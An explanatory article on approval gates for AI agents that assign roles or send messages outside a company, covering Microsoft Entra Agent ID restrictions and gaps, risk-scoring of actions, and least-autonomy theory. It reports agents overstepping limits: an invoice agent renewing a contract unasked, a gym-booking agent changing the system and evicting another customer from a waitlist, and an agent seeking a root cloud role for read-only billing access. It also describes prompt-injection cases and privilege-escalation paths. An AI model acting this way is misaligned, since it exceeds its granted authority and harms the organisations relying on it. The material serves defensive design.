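# Approval gates for AI agents that grant permissions or send messages outside an organisation

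## How does an AI agent come to be able to grant roles or send mail?

An approval gate stops an action until a person or an independent check allows it. Companies now put these gates in front of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by choosing their own steps and calling tools. A tool is any operation that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox or adding someone to a group. Companies commonly require approval for permission grants and external messages. A permission grant is any action that changes what a person, application or agent may do. An external message is anything an agent sends or publishes that people or systems outside the organisation can receive.

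A model on its own produces only text. Before an agent can assign a role or send an email, somebody has to connect it to a suitable tool and let it use an account with the right permission. Most of what can go wrong later depends on how that person sets up this access.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee, Alice, asks an agent to book a meeting with a colleague on Thursday. Her message goes to the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its tool calls. The harness sends the model Alice's message and a description of each tool and the arguments it takes. If the model picks the calendar tool, its reply contains the tool's name and the arguments (the attendee, day and hour).

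At this point, no calendar has changed. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness takes the arguments, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then request another tool. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, but the great majority of tool calls go to code that the customer wrote and runs.

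To book the meeting, the harness calls an API, an interface through which one program makes requests of another. For Microsoft 365 this is usually Microsoft Graph, which covers mail, calendars, files and the company's directory of users. Each call includes an access token, a signed piece of data. According to Microsoft, an agent's token records the person or agent in whose name the call is made, the agent making it, the API the token is meant for, and any scopes that apply. A scope is a named permission, such as Calendars.ReadWrite or Mail.Send, that determines which kinds of API call the token allows.

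The API then checks the token. Microsoft's library for API developers checks that a trusted authority signed the token, that the token is meant for this API, that it has not expired, and that its scopes or roles cover the operation. The API adds the meeting to the calendar if every check passes, but if the scope is missing it returns the error "403 Forbidden" and leaves the calendar unchanged.

However, the API receives only a token and some arguments, not Alice's message. If the token and arguments are valid, the request passes the scope check, whatever Alice asked for.

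### Whose permission the agent uses

A token can carry a scope only if a user or administrator has already agreed to let the application hold it, a decision called consent. In the usual case, as Microsoft describes it, a person signing in to an application for the first time sees a prompt that names the publisher and lists the permissions the application wants. What the person agrees to depends heavily on which of two types of permission the prompt lists.

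To manage Alice's calendar, an agent needs a delegated permission, which lets it act for a signed-in user but never beyond what that user may do. In Microsoft's documentation on agents, Alice consents to the calendar permission, and the agent can then manage her calendar and nobody else's. The agent can do only what is allowed by both the scopes Alice agreed to and her own rights. A scope's name can therefore suggest more access than the agent gets. Microsoft explains that when an application holds Files.Read.All as a delegated permission for a user called Tom, it can read only the files Tom could already open, although the name suggests every file in the company.

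So a delegated permission gives an agent about as much access as the person it acts for. Most employees have modest access, but an IT administrator may have much more. Microsoft's most powerful delegated permission, Directory.AccessAsUser.All, allows nearly every operation on the company's directory, and Microsoft does not let agents hold it.

A background agent that resolves meeting clashes overnight, when nobody is signed in, needs an application permission. The application holds this permission in its own right, and it often covers the whole organisation. The scope can have the same name as before, but Microsoft says that Calendars.ReadWrite, held as an application permission, lets a program create, read, change and delete events in all calendars. Microsoft's guidance for developers also notes that a program holding Mail.Send as an application permission can send mail as any user in the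 organisation. Alice's agent can reach only the one calendar she agreed to, while the background agent can reach every mailbox because an administrator consented once on behalf of everyone, perhaps months ago.

Because delegated and application permissions differ so much in reach, different people can consent to them. Users can usually consent to delegated permissions over their own data, unless company policy forbids it. Only a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator can consent to application permissions for Microsoft Graph.

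The standard advice for both types is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. An application that just displays a user's profile needs User.Read, not User.ReadWrite, which would also let it change the profile. Microsoft makes part of this advice a fixed rule for agents. An agent that draws organisation charts may hold User.Read.All, which covers every profile in the company, but Microsoft does not allow it to hold User.ReadWrite.All.

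### The agent's own account

The background agent has no user to act for, so it needs its own account. This account, called an agent identity, identifies the agent to a company's systems, and administrators assign roles and permissions to it. Without one, a company has to treat the agent as a generic application or as a full user, and neither fits well. Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, has been generally available since 1 May 2026. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) describes an agent identity as the primary identity an agent uses to sign in to systems, and says the identity has no credentials of its own.

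Each agent identity belongs to a blueprint, a template from which a company can create many agents of the same kind. To get a token for an agent, the software running it first proves that it represents the blueprint and receives one token, then exchanges that for a second one in the agent's name. Microsoft documents each call in this sequence. An administrator can also grant permissions to the blueprint, and every agent made from it inherits them, including agents created after the grant. This avoids many repeated consent prompts.

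Some systems accept only user accounts, so an agent identity can also have one. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, which documents a product still in preview, describes agents with their own mailbox and file storage, a place in the organisation chart and a name that colleagues can mention in a Teams chat. An agent can therefore send mail from its own mailbox or as the person it is acting for.

An application role, or app role, is a role that an application defines and an administrator assigns to a user, a group or another application. Microsoft explains that when a user gets an app role, the application appears among that user's apps. When another application gets one, the assignment is an application permission of the kind the background agent holds. Microsoft uses "app role" and "application permission" almost interchangeably for this second case, which confuses many newcomers.

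Assigning a role to a person and giving a program access to every mailbox take much the same API call. Each is a short request to Microsoft Graph with three fields, which identify the recipient, the application that defines the role, and the role itself. Microsoft's instructions for granting an agent its permissions this way require a token that holds the AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All permission, whose name does not distinguish harmless assignments from dangerous ones.

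### Allow, ask or forbid

The harness can intervene between the model's request and the API call. A rule can allow a proposed action, require someone's approval first, or forbid it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has these three kinds of rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks the rules that forbid first, then those that require approval, then those that allow, and applies the first match. A narrow permission therefore cannot override a broad prohibition. If one rule forbids all commands to Amazon's cloud service and another allows a command that lists stored files, Claude Code blocks the listing.

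Office products offer the same choice under other names. When a company connects Claude to one of its applications, Anthropic lets an administrator set the tools that write or delete to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic says that even if a user of Claude's browser extension chooses to allow all actions on a website, Claude will still ask before granting authorisations there.

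"Ask" is the approval gate. The user often answers, but another person or an automated reviewer can do so instead. An automated reviewer is a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's proposed action. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user.

A company can also forbid an action at a later point that the harness doesn't control, as Microsoft does in its identity system. If a developer lists a blocked permission among those an agent requires, the system rejects the request with an error, and no administrator can override it by consenting. The agent therefore never gets the permission, whereas a harness rule stops a call that the agent may well have permission to make.

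Instructing a model to ask before it sends anything helps, but instructions only shape what the model tries to do. Claude Code's permission rules hold whatever the model has read, because the software enforces them. This matters most under prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content an agent reads, to make it act for someone other than its user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One of the emails contains text that calls for a payment. The agent hands the job to a second agent that deals with finance, without passing on that the user had asked only for a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because the credential identifies the caller but doesn't show that a stranger's email prompted the call.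 The review concludes that a system should treat a model's output as one input to the decision on whether an action may go ahead, and never as the decision.

### An onboarding agent

In one example, a firm of 500 people uses an agent to prepare accounts and paperwork for new arrivals. A manager tells the agent that a contractor starts on Monday and will work on one of the firm's projects. The agent must give the contractor access to the project application, which means assigning an app role. It must also email a welcome pack to the contractor's private address, because the contractor has no company mailbox yet.

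The manager asked for both tasks, and both are routine. The first grants a permission, so someone who could not open the project application on Friday can open it on Monday. The second sends a message outside the firm, which puts the welcome pack in a mailbox the firm does not control.

### Access and authority

Once the firm has connected both tools, valid tokens let the agent into the systems, but they don't establish whether it is allowed to assign a particular role to a particular contractor or send a particular attachment to a particular address.

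OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, illustrates the gap with another invoice-processing agent, this time with no attacker involved. The agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, so every technical check passes. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise a new commitment and take it to a manager, while conventional software would stop because the case fell outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that the renewal serves its task and pay for it.

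OpenAI proposes tying authority to the task. When someone gives an agent a job, the system creates a token that records who asked and what the job permits. The agent's software can exchange this token only for narrower, short-lived credentials for a particular resource and action. A sensitive step outside those bounds needs a new grant or a stronger approval. The invoice agent could then keep paying approved invoices, while the renewal would wait for a person with the authority to sign.

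## Which agent actions carry the highest risk for a company's systems?

The riskiest agent actions are those that nobody can undo, that reach people outside the company, or that give someone new access. Examples include payments, mail to customers, public file links, permanent deletions and permission grants. Any of these is more dangerous if nobody is likely to notice it, or if text written by an outsider can trigger it. An office agent takes far more steps in a day than anyone could usefully approve, so a company has to choose which ones a person should review.

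### Five tests for an action

Most schemes start with whether someone can undo the action. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort the actions an agent might take in a bank into twelve classes and grade them mainly by reversibility. They grade a draft email as fully reversible, a note on a case as reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse, and a payment as irreversible. Some actions are harder to undo than they look. Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

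An action also carries more risk if it reaches people outside the company. If an agent sends the wrong spreadsheet to a colleague, an administrator can still remove it from the colleague's mailbox, but nobody at the company can remove it from a customer's. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on small models working as agents, similarly classifies an unsent draft as a reversible, low-impact change and mail to an external recipient as one tier higher. Moving a meeting is also in the higher tier if the calendar notifies attendees.

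Actions that expand someone's authority need a separate test because they make further actions possible. Granting the wrong role can do more damage than making one mistaken payment, since the role may let its holder make many payments. Hsu and colleagues call permission changes "risk-amplifying" and place them second to last on their scale, just before the class in which an agent creates other agents or gives them credentials.

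Harm lasts longer when nobody notices it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with help from agencies in four other countries, describes how harm could go unnoticed. In one scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has write access to the whole file system. In another, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

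The last test is whether untrusted content can trigger the action. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including one that runs arbitrary commands, and placed instructions in the files it had to read. Without defences, the agent behaved unsafely in 90% of runs. The experiment had only ten runs per scenario and used a model that is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current products. But it does show that part of the risk comes from what an agent reads. An outsider can steer an agent that reads incoming mail much more easily than one that reads only documents written by trusted staff.

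IMDA assesses risk by how severe and how likely the harm would be. The tests of whether an action can be undone and whether it involves outsiders or authority mostly concern severity, and the test for untrusted content concerns likelihood. Whether anyone would notice affects how much harm builds up before somebody stops it.

### Ten actions compared

The table below applies the tests to ten office actions. The author assigned the scores, which do not come from a published standard. They assume that the agent reads mail from outside the company, and they are based on what would happen if it chose the wrong target or the wrong content.

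A score of 0 means little concern and 2 means a lot. The middle score needs more explanation:

- For undoing, 1 means that someone can stop the effect but cannot take back what has already happened. An administrator can cancel a file link, for example, but cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.
- For authority, 1 means access to a single item.
- For notice, 1 means that someone will probably find out in the ordinary course of work, perhaps late. A 2 means that only a person who checks a log or a settings page will see it.
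- For outside content, 1 means that hidden text would have to divert the agent from its task. A 2 means that the task itself usually involves responding to something an outsider wrote.

| Action | Hard to undo | Reaches outsiders | Enlarges authority | Easy to miss | Outside content can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an internal file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Draft a reply to a customer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
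| Send mail to a colleague | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Send mail to a customer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Share a file by a link anyone can open | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Give an employee an app role | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Give a program an application permission over all mailboxes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Create a rule that forwards mail to an outside address | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Permanently delete customer records | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
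| Pay a supplier's invoice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A good rule is to review any action that scores 2 in one of the first three columns, since each of these describes harm that is difficult to contain. Seven of the ten actions meet this condition, and the last two columns help a company decide which of them to deal with first. Adding up the rows instead would be misleading, because permanent deletion would total 4, only one more than reading a file, although it may destroy the only copy of a record.

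Once the agent has created the forwarding rule, the mail system sends every later message to the outsider without further action by the agent, so a gate on the agent's own outgoing mail would not stop them. Goel counts changes of this kind as a separate category of risk because they remain in place after the agent has finished.

Reading a file is the hardest action to rank by risk. It changes nothing, and Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous agent that can only read to be less risky than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that sensitive data can make reading considerably riskier. A salary file does no harm while its contents stay with the agent, but the agent may later put them in an email.

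### Measuring a whole agent

The tests above rank single actions. For comparing whole agents, OpenAI proposes three measures in its enterprise guide:

- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the company's controls have taken effect.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential result the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

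The reachable surface of the onboarding agent that gives a contractor a role and emails a welcome pack might include every role in the company, every file it could attach and every email address in the world. If the firm limits the agent to roles in one project application and to addresses that the personnel department has recorded, the effective blast radius shrinks to something like the wrong project role or the wrong attachment. If the firm also requires approval for both actions, the most the agent can do through them without approval is request a role and draft an email.

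An approval gate on one action does not restrict an agent's other actions. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before sending limits what the agent can send, but it has already read the sensitive records and may have another permitted way to disclose them. OpenAI therefore advises companies to review capabilities in combination as well as individually. Access to sensitive data and the ability to send mail outside the company may each be acceptable alone, but together they make a leak possible.

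In one case in Goel's experiment, the agent could run a script that would send secrets out. The agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs without defences. Developers often allow each type of step involved, but combining the steps created the danger.

### A renewal that every component permits

When OpenAI's invoice agent tries to renew the document-signing subscription, the payment passes both the approved-vendor check and the payment limit. Both checks work correctly, but neither establishes whether anyone at the company wants another year of the service. Unlike a normal invoice payment, which settles a debt that someone has already agreed to, the renewal creates a new one. The payment limit caps the money that leaves the account today but doesn't restrict the terms of the contract.

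The company has to separate routine invoices from unwanted renewals by their effect, so that "pay an approved invoice" and "enter a contract" count as different actions even though both use the payment service. Tightening the checks would not help much, because a limit low enough to stop every renewal would also stop many ordinary invoices, and the company would lose most of the benefit of the agent. The payment row in the table doesn't separate the two either, because it gives them identical scores. OpenAI recommends recording the expected effect of each capability for similar reasons.

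### What the published lists have in common

Several organisations have published examples of actions that may need review. In OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, the reasons for extra review are that an action can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. The examples are:

- sending any kind of message, including comments and invitations
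- adding, changing or removing files and records
- altering the settings for accounts, access, sharing or security
- buying something or moving money in another way
- passing on sensitive information, for example about someone's health or finances

OpenAI's enterprise guide advises security managers to require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also want companies to hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

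All four lists cover deletion or changes to records and some kind of external communication. Three also name payments. The agencies' examples do not, although their procurement scenario is largely about payments.

Permission changes receive less consistent treatment. OpenAI's help page lists them outright, and the agencies go further by telling developers to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Neither IMDA's examples nor the checklist in OpenAI's enterprise guide mentions them by name. A company that copied either list word for word could gate a routine email to a customer and let an agent hand out an administrator role. (Both documents do recommend limiting an agent's access in other ways.)

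The lists also differ in how much they cover. OpenAI's help page includes any edit to a file and any message, even one to a colleague, while the agencies include deletion only of critical records. Only IMDA recommends approval when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database unrelated to its work, and suggests that users may set their own limits, for example on the size of a purchase.

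The best-known security list, from OWASP (2025), a community that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ways agents fail. Its ten entries include poisoned memory, failures that spread from one system to the next, and polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. The list helps a company understand why an agent might go wrong, but it does not specify which actions to hold for approval. Auth0, a company that sells login software, makes its own selection and recommends a second check before an agent moves money, deletes records or changes system settings.

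*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on an agent's requests, found that they set similar boundaries. They were warier of requests involving sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions or anything beyond the task. Yet 57.0% of those surveyed said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, slightly more than the 55.1% who said the same of safeguards on risky actions. A vendor's good reputation may be a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it does not make a deletion easier to undo.

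These lists reflect the judgement of people who work on security, and none ranks actions by how often agents have caused harm by taking them. The agreement between the lists is a reasonable basis for a first policy, but weaker evidence than a count of incidents would be.

### When the same action is routine or disastrous

Any list that ranks actions by type has a serious weakness, because the same type of action can carry very different risks. Deleting one duplicate contact and deleting the whole customer database may use the same command, so a rule about "deletion" will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. *Do I Need the Cloud?* therefore assigns risk to the tool together with its arguments, and a deletion with a filter can fall into a lower tier than one without. The table above shares this weakness, since it gives identical scores to an app role for one employee and a permission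 over every mailbox, though the second could do far more damage.

An agent can also take harmful actions during a task that seems low-risk. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports on an agent that was booking gym classes in Australia. Without approval, it changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

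Labels can also be ambiguous. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its IT tickets by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was practical. Its agent handles "access requests" without an engineer, in the same tier as password resets, but may not handle "permission modifications". Fulfilling an access request normally means changing someone's permissions, and the risk depends on which access the person wants, so the boundary between the two categories is unclear from their names alone.

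One response is to judge each action in context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 agent systems and finds that most ask for approval based on the type of call, for example before every terminal command. A few estimate the risk and ask only when it exceeds a threshold. This can spare users many pointless prompts, but the estimate may be wrong. If a model makes the estimate, the hidden text that misleads the agent might mislead that model too.

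A company could also sort actions into finer categories. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. A company with hundreds of tools would have to revise its rules whenever a tool changed.

Fixed categories are still the better starting point, because ordinary software can apply them regardless of what the model has read. The level of review should then rise or fall with facts that software can check, such as the number of records, the recipient's domain, the name of the role and whether a file link is public. The agent's own account of why an action is safe should not affect it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise advise that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

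According to IMDA, developers using Tencent's coding agent can approve a type of command in advance, such as one that fetches documentation from a website. The system can ask for approval again if a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file to the computer.

Some context is harder to check, particularly whose interests an action affects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that permissions should name people as well as resources, because access to a shared calendar does not include authority to cancel someone else's meeting. At the gym, such a rule would let the agent change its own user's bookings but not anyone else's place on the waiting list. The booking system would have to record who owns each place and check ownership on every request.

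## Why are permission grants gated or forbidden?

Most agent actions use authority that the agent already has, but a permission grant creates new authority. Someone who wrongly receives an administrator role may then give roles to others. The new access also remains after the task ends, until somebody removes it.

A grant can also remove the agent's own limits. A company may let an agent send email but not delete files. If the agent can also grant permissions, it can give itself the right to delete files. This can happen without malice or an attacker, because an agent that gets a "403 Forbidden" error halfway through a task may treat the missing permission as another problem to fix.

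### Permissions that can enlarge themselves

An application needs the AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All permission to assign app roles through Microsoft Graph. According to Microsoft, this permission lets an application manage grants of application permissions for any API, including Microsoft Graph. One of those application permissions gives access to every mailbox in the company, so a program that holds only AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All can give itself that access. Microsoft warns that permissions of this kind let an application "grant additional privileges to itself, other applications, or any user".

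RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory has a similar effect on directory roles, which make someone an administrator of some part of a company's Microsoft systems. The reference page *RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory* explains that an application with this permission can add and remove members of those roles, and gives the same warning. A third permission, DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, covers delegated permissions. Microsoft cautions that it lets an application raise the privileges of any application, user or group.

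Application.ReadWrite.All lets a program manage other applications' credentials, and with those credentials it can act as those applications. Microsoft therefore advises caution with this permission too, even though its description rules out managing consent. A company can't judge an agent's power by counting its scopes, since one scope of this kind may give it more power than fifty ordinary ones.

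Any check on an agent's permission grant has to come before the call that makes the grant. Microsoft warns that when a program grants permissions through Microsoft Graph, the grant takes effect immediately and nobody reviews or confirms it. Revoking it requires a separate request, and Microsoft notes that after someone deletes a delegated grant, access tokens already issued under it keep working until they expire.

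### What Microsoft forbids agents to hold

Microsoft Entra Agent ID restricts the directory roles and Microsoft Graph permissions that agents can be given. Agents cannot hold roles such as Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. Administrators also cannot give an agent a custom role or add it to a group that can be assigned directory roles. Without the rule on groups, an agent could gain a forbidden role by joining a group that had it.

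Microsoft's list of blocked Graph permissions has 59 entries. The table below groups the most important ones by what they would let an agent do.

| Effect | Examples of blocked permissions |
|---|---|
| Grant permissions or roles | AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory |
| Control applications or create agents | Application.ReadWrite.All, AgentIdentity.Create, AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All |
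| Control people's accounts and groups | User.ReadWrite.All, UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All, GroupMember.ReadWrite.All |
| Change security policy | Policy.ReadWrite.AuthenticationMethod, Policy.ReadWrite.PermissionGrant |
| Read or change content across the company | Files.ReadWrite.All, Sites.FullControl.All, Chat.Read.All |

Even a Global Administrator cannot consent to these permissions for an agent. Microsoft's reason is that many powerful functions in its directory were designed for a human administrator who acts with careful intent. An agent works quickly and at scale, and with the same powers it might unexpectedly delete users or change security settings.

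Microsoft's list of permissions that administrators cannot grant to agents contains no mail permissions. An administrator can let an agent send mail as anyone in the company but cannot let it assign app roles, so Microsoft treats granting permissions as more dangerous than sending mail.

The onboarding agent has to give a contractor an app role in the project application, but under Entra Agent ID it cannot hold the permission that the usual API call requires. The firm can have a person make the assignment, or connect the agent to a separate program that holds the permission. In the second case, the agent can trigger grants that it could not make itself, and the checks in that program matter more than Microsoft's list.

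The restrictions apply only if the company registers the agent as an agent identity. If it registers the agent as an ordinary application, the agent can still receive AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All with an administrator's consent.

### Powerful roles on the permitted list

Microsoft states that agents can hold only lower-privileged directory roles, "such as a reader role". In mid-2026 its list of permitted roles had more than 80 entries. Many are modest, such as Printer Technician and Message Center Reader. An agent may hold Directory Readers but not Directory Writers, which Microsoft labels as privileged. Several other permitted roles are hard to describe as low-privilege:

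- Exchange Administrator can manage all aspects of Exchange, the company's mail system, according to Microsoft (2026). That includes rules that forward mail to outside addresses.
- SharePoint Administrator has the equivalent control over SharePoint, where many companies keep their shared files.
- Customer LockBox Access Approver can decide whether Microsoft's engineers may open the company's data during a support case.
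- AI Administrator can manage other agents and consent to many of the permissions they request.

The role list and the permission list are not well aligned. Microsoft does not allow an agent to have the Graph permission for full control of SharePoint sites, yet an administrator can assign the same agent the SharePoint Administrator role. Roles can also give broader access than scopes. Microsoft notes that permissions from a built-in role do not limit an application to Microsoft Graph.

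In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* (2026) announced that AI Administrators could consent on behalf of the whole company to any permissions that applications and agents request, except application permissions for Microsoft Graph. An AI Administrator can therefore approve delegated permissions for every user, and application permissions for other APIs. The role also allows them to create, change and delete agents and manage the agents' credentials.

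Microsoft designed the role for people, so that companies would not need a Global Administrator for routine work. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Roles to Manage AI* advises companies to give people privileged AI roles only with approval and for a limited time. It is odd that an agent may hold the role when Microsoft advises such caution with people.

An independent test found similar gaps in the permission list. *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes about two weeks of experiments by Compass Security, a security-testing firm. The tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to an agent identity, and the system blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 are presumably harmless, but Compass Security classified six of them, all Microsoft Graph application permissions, as dangerous. These six concern applications, role assignments and privileged groups,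 and some have much the same effect as a permission that Microsoft blocks.

Compass Security also found that agents can be given the Windows 365 Administrator role, which can manage security groups, even though Microsoft blocks the Graph permissions for changing groups. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the tester met no restrictions and could make an agent an Owner, one of the most powerful roles. Microsoft advises giving an agent on Azure a narrow role on a single resource, such as permission to read one key store, but the tester found nothing that enforced this.

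The firm then ran roughly 460 tests of who can control an agent, of which only 60 succeeded. The AI Administrator and Agent ID Administrator roles could both perform every action tested on an agent's blueprint, which holds the credentials for all agents made from it. Agent ID Administrator is not on the permitted list, presumably because an agent with that role could take over other agents, but AI Administrator is on the list despite offering much the same control.

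Compass Security warns that the product is changing quickly, and Microsoft expects its lists to evolve, so individual entries may soon be out of date. An agent gets one of these roles only if an administrator assigns it. But a permitted role is not necessarily safe, so a company needs its own shorter list of permitted roles, which should exclude at least AI Administrator and any role that manages a whole service.

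### A request for read-only billing access

An agent can also grant far too much access while trying to do what someone asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an incident inside the company. Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing but tried to grant a root-level cloud role with full administrative control over everything in the account. An automated reviewer detected that the role didn't match the request and blocked the action.

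Anthropic does not explain why Claude chose that role, but ordinary testing might miss such a mistake. A role with full control lets its holder read the bills, so if the agent or the user had checked whether the new access worked, the check would have passed. Agents and people get much less feedback about roles that are too broad than about roles that are too narrow, because only those that are too narrow produce errors and complaints.

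The incident shows that a gate on grants has to compare the role with the request. A check only for whether the user wanted some kind of billing access would have let the administrator role through. But one incident doesn't show how often such incidents happen, and Anthropic chose this one as an example of its reviewer working well.

Microsoft's ban on Global Administrator would not have helped in a case like this either, because it covers roles in the company directory. Cloud platforms have separate roles for their own resources, and Compass Security found no limits on the ones in Azure.

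### One approval for many agents

When agents inherit permissions, one careless grant can become hundreds. In Entra Agent ID, an agent inherits a permission from its blueprint if the permission is marked as inheritable in the blueprint and an administrator has consented to it for the blueprint's entry in the company's directory.

Suppose a firm has 50 agents built from one blueprint, and one of them needs to read the staff directory. Adding the permission to the blueprint is quick, but it also gives the permission to the other 49 agents and to any agent the firm later creates from that blueprint, including agents created for purposes that nobody considered when the administrator consented.

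A blueprint can list its inheritable permissions one by one, up to 40 for each of ten applications, or it can let agents inherit all the permissions available for an application. Microsoft explains that with the broader setting, any scope someone later grants to the blueprint passes to the agents automatically. It recommends starting with a short explicit list and blocks inheritance of some high-privilege scopes.

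Inherited permissions are also hard to see. Compass Security found that they do not appear when an administrator inspects the agent identity. To learn what an agent can do, the administrator has to examine the blueprint's settings and the permissions granted to its directory entry. A reviewer who looks only at the agent may see an almost empty list and approve another permission on that basis.

Blueprints from outside suppliers need more care. The supplier keeps the credentials in its own systems, while the agents work inside the customer's. Compass Security found that a blueprint can always create further agents, and these inherit whatever the customer has already approved. The administrator's approval therefore covers every agent the supplier creates from the blueprint, though the administrator may think it covers only one. Compass Security advises checking the publisher, the permissions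 and the business purpose before consenting, and refusing high-impact permissions without a clear need.

### Permissions that combine across agents

A group of agents may have too much authority even when each agent's permissions are sensible. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is too narrow for agents because it is applied to one identity at a time. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access, or be able to influence another agent that has permissions it lacks. Parisel proposes a second principle, least autonomy, which limits what an agent can bring about through others as well as what it can do directly.

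The theory starts by measuring how far apart two resources are in the company, which it treats as a tree with the whole organisation at the top and divisions, departments and teams below. The distance between two different resources is F / 2^(2D + 1). D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the top as 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data. If F stays the same, each extra level that two resources share divides the distance by four.

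In Parisel's worked example, a market-risk report belongs to the finance department and a deployment policy to engineering. Both departments are in the operations division, one level below the top, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 / 8, or about 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources within one finance team, where D is 3, are about 0.014 apart.

The next step is to find which agents can influence each other. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The theory then uses the greatest distance between what the first agent can write and what the second can read, or between any of their actions if they exchange messages. The link counts if this distance reaches a threshold the company chose. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach through links that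 count.

Two agents in the example show why this matters for grants. The first writes evidence for a review and seeks access to a restricted release. The second reads the evidence and decides whether to give the first access. Each stays well within the example's single-agent limit of 0.5, but the first has some control over its own access because it can shape the evidence the second relies on. Parisel calls this decision manipulation.

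An administrator could have approved each of these permissions separately without making an obvious mistake, since letting one agent submit evidence is reasonable and so is letting another act on it. The problem appears only when someone looks at both agents together. Under the theory, there is also a problem in the reverse case, where an agent that can approve access influences the agent that receives it, and in cases where linked agents reach into two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

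An agent with the Customer LockBox role can approve someone else's access to customer data without needing access itself. If the agent also reads support tickets, whoever writes them may influence its decision.

Parisel tests the theory only on an invented company and acknowledges its limits. The model identifies possible influence but does not show that any agent has used it. It ignores timing, conditional approvals and delays in revoking access. It also treats the distance between reading a record and deleting it as zero, because both actions concern the same resource. The results depend on the company describing its resources and approval rules accurately, which is a lot of work for a firm with thousands of applications.

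The theory also tends to warn too often, because it assumes that any two agents able to exchange messages can influence each other in both directions. A firm that puts all its agents in one chat channel could get a flood of alerts. The theory is probably more useful for the checks it suggests than for its numbers. Before approving a grant to an agent, an administrator should find out who can write to the material the agent reads and whose access the agent can change.

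### Grants that an agent could make

Not every grant needs a person's approval. Any sizeable company handles a constant stream of routine access requests, and new staff can't work while they wait for access. Delay also weakens security, because managers who are tired of waiting tend to ask for broad, permanent access to avoid asking again. Dayos, the automation company in Singapore's guidance, already lets its agent handle access requests without an engineer.

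The best grants to let an agent make without approval are those whose worst outcome is small. Suppose an onboarding agent may give contractors ordinary access to one project application for 30 days. If it picks the wrong contractor, that person can see one project for a month at most. That mistake is worth avoiding, but busy help desks already make comparable ones.

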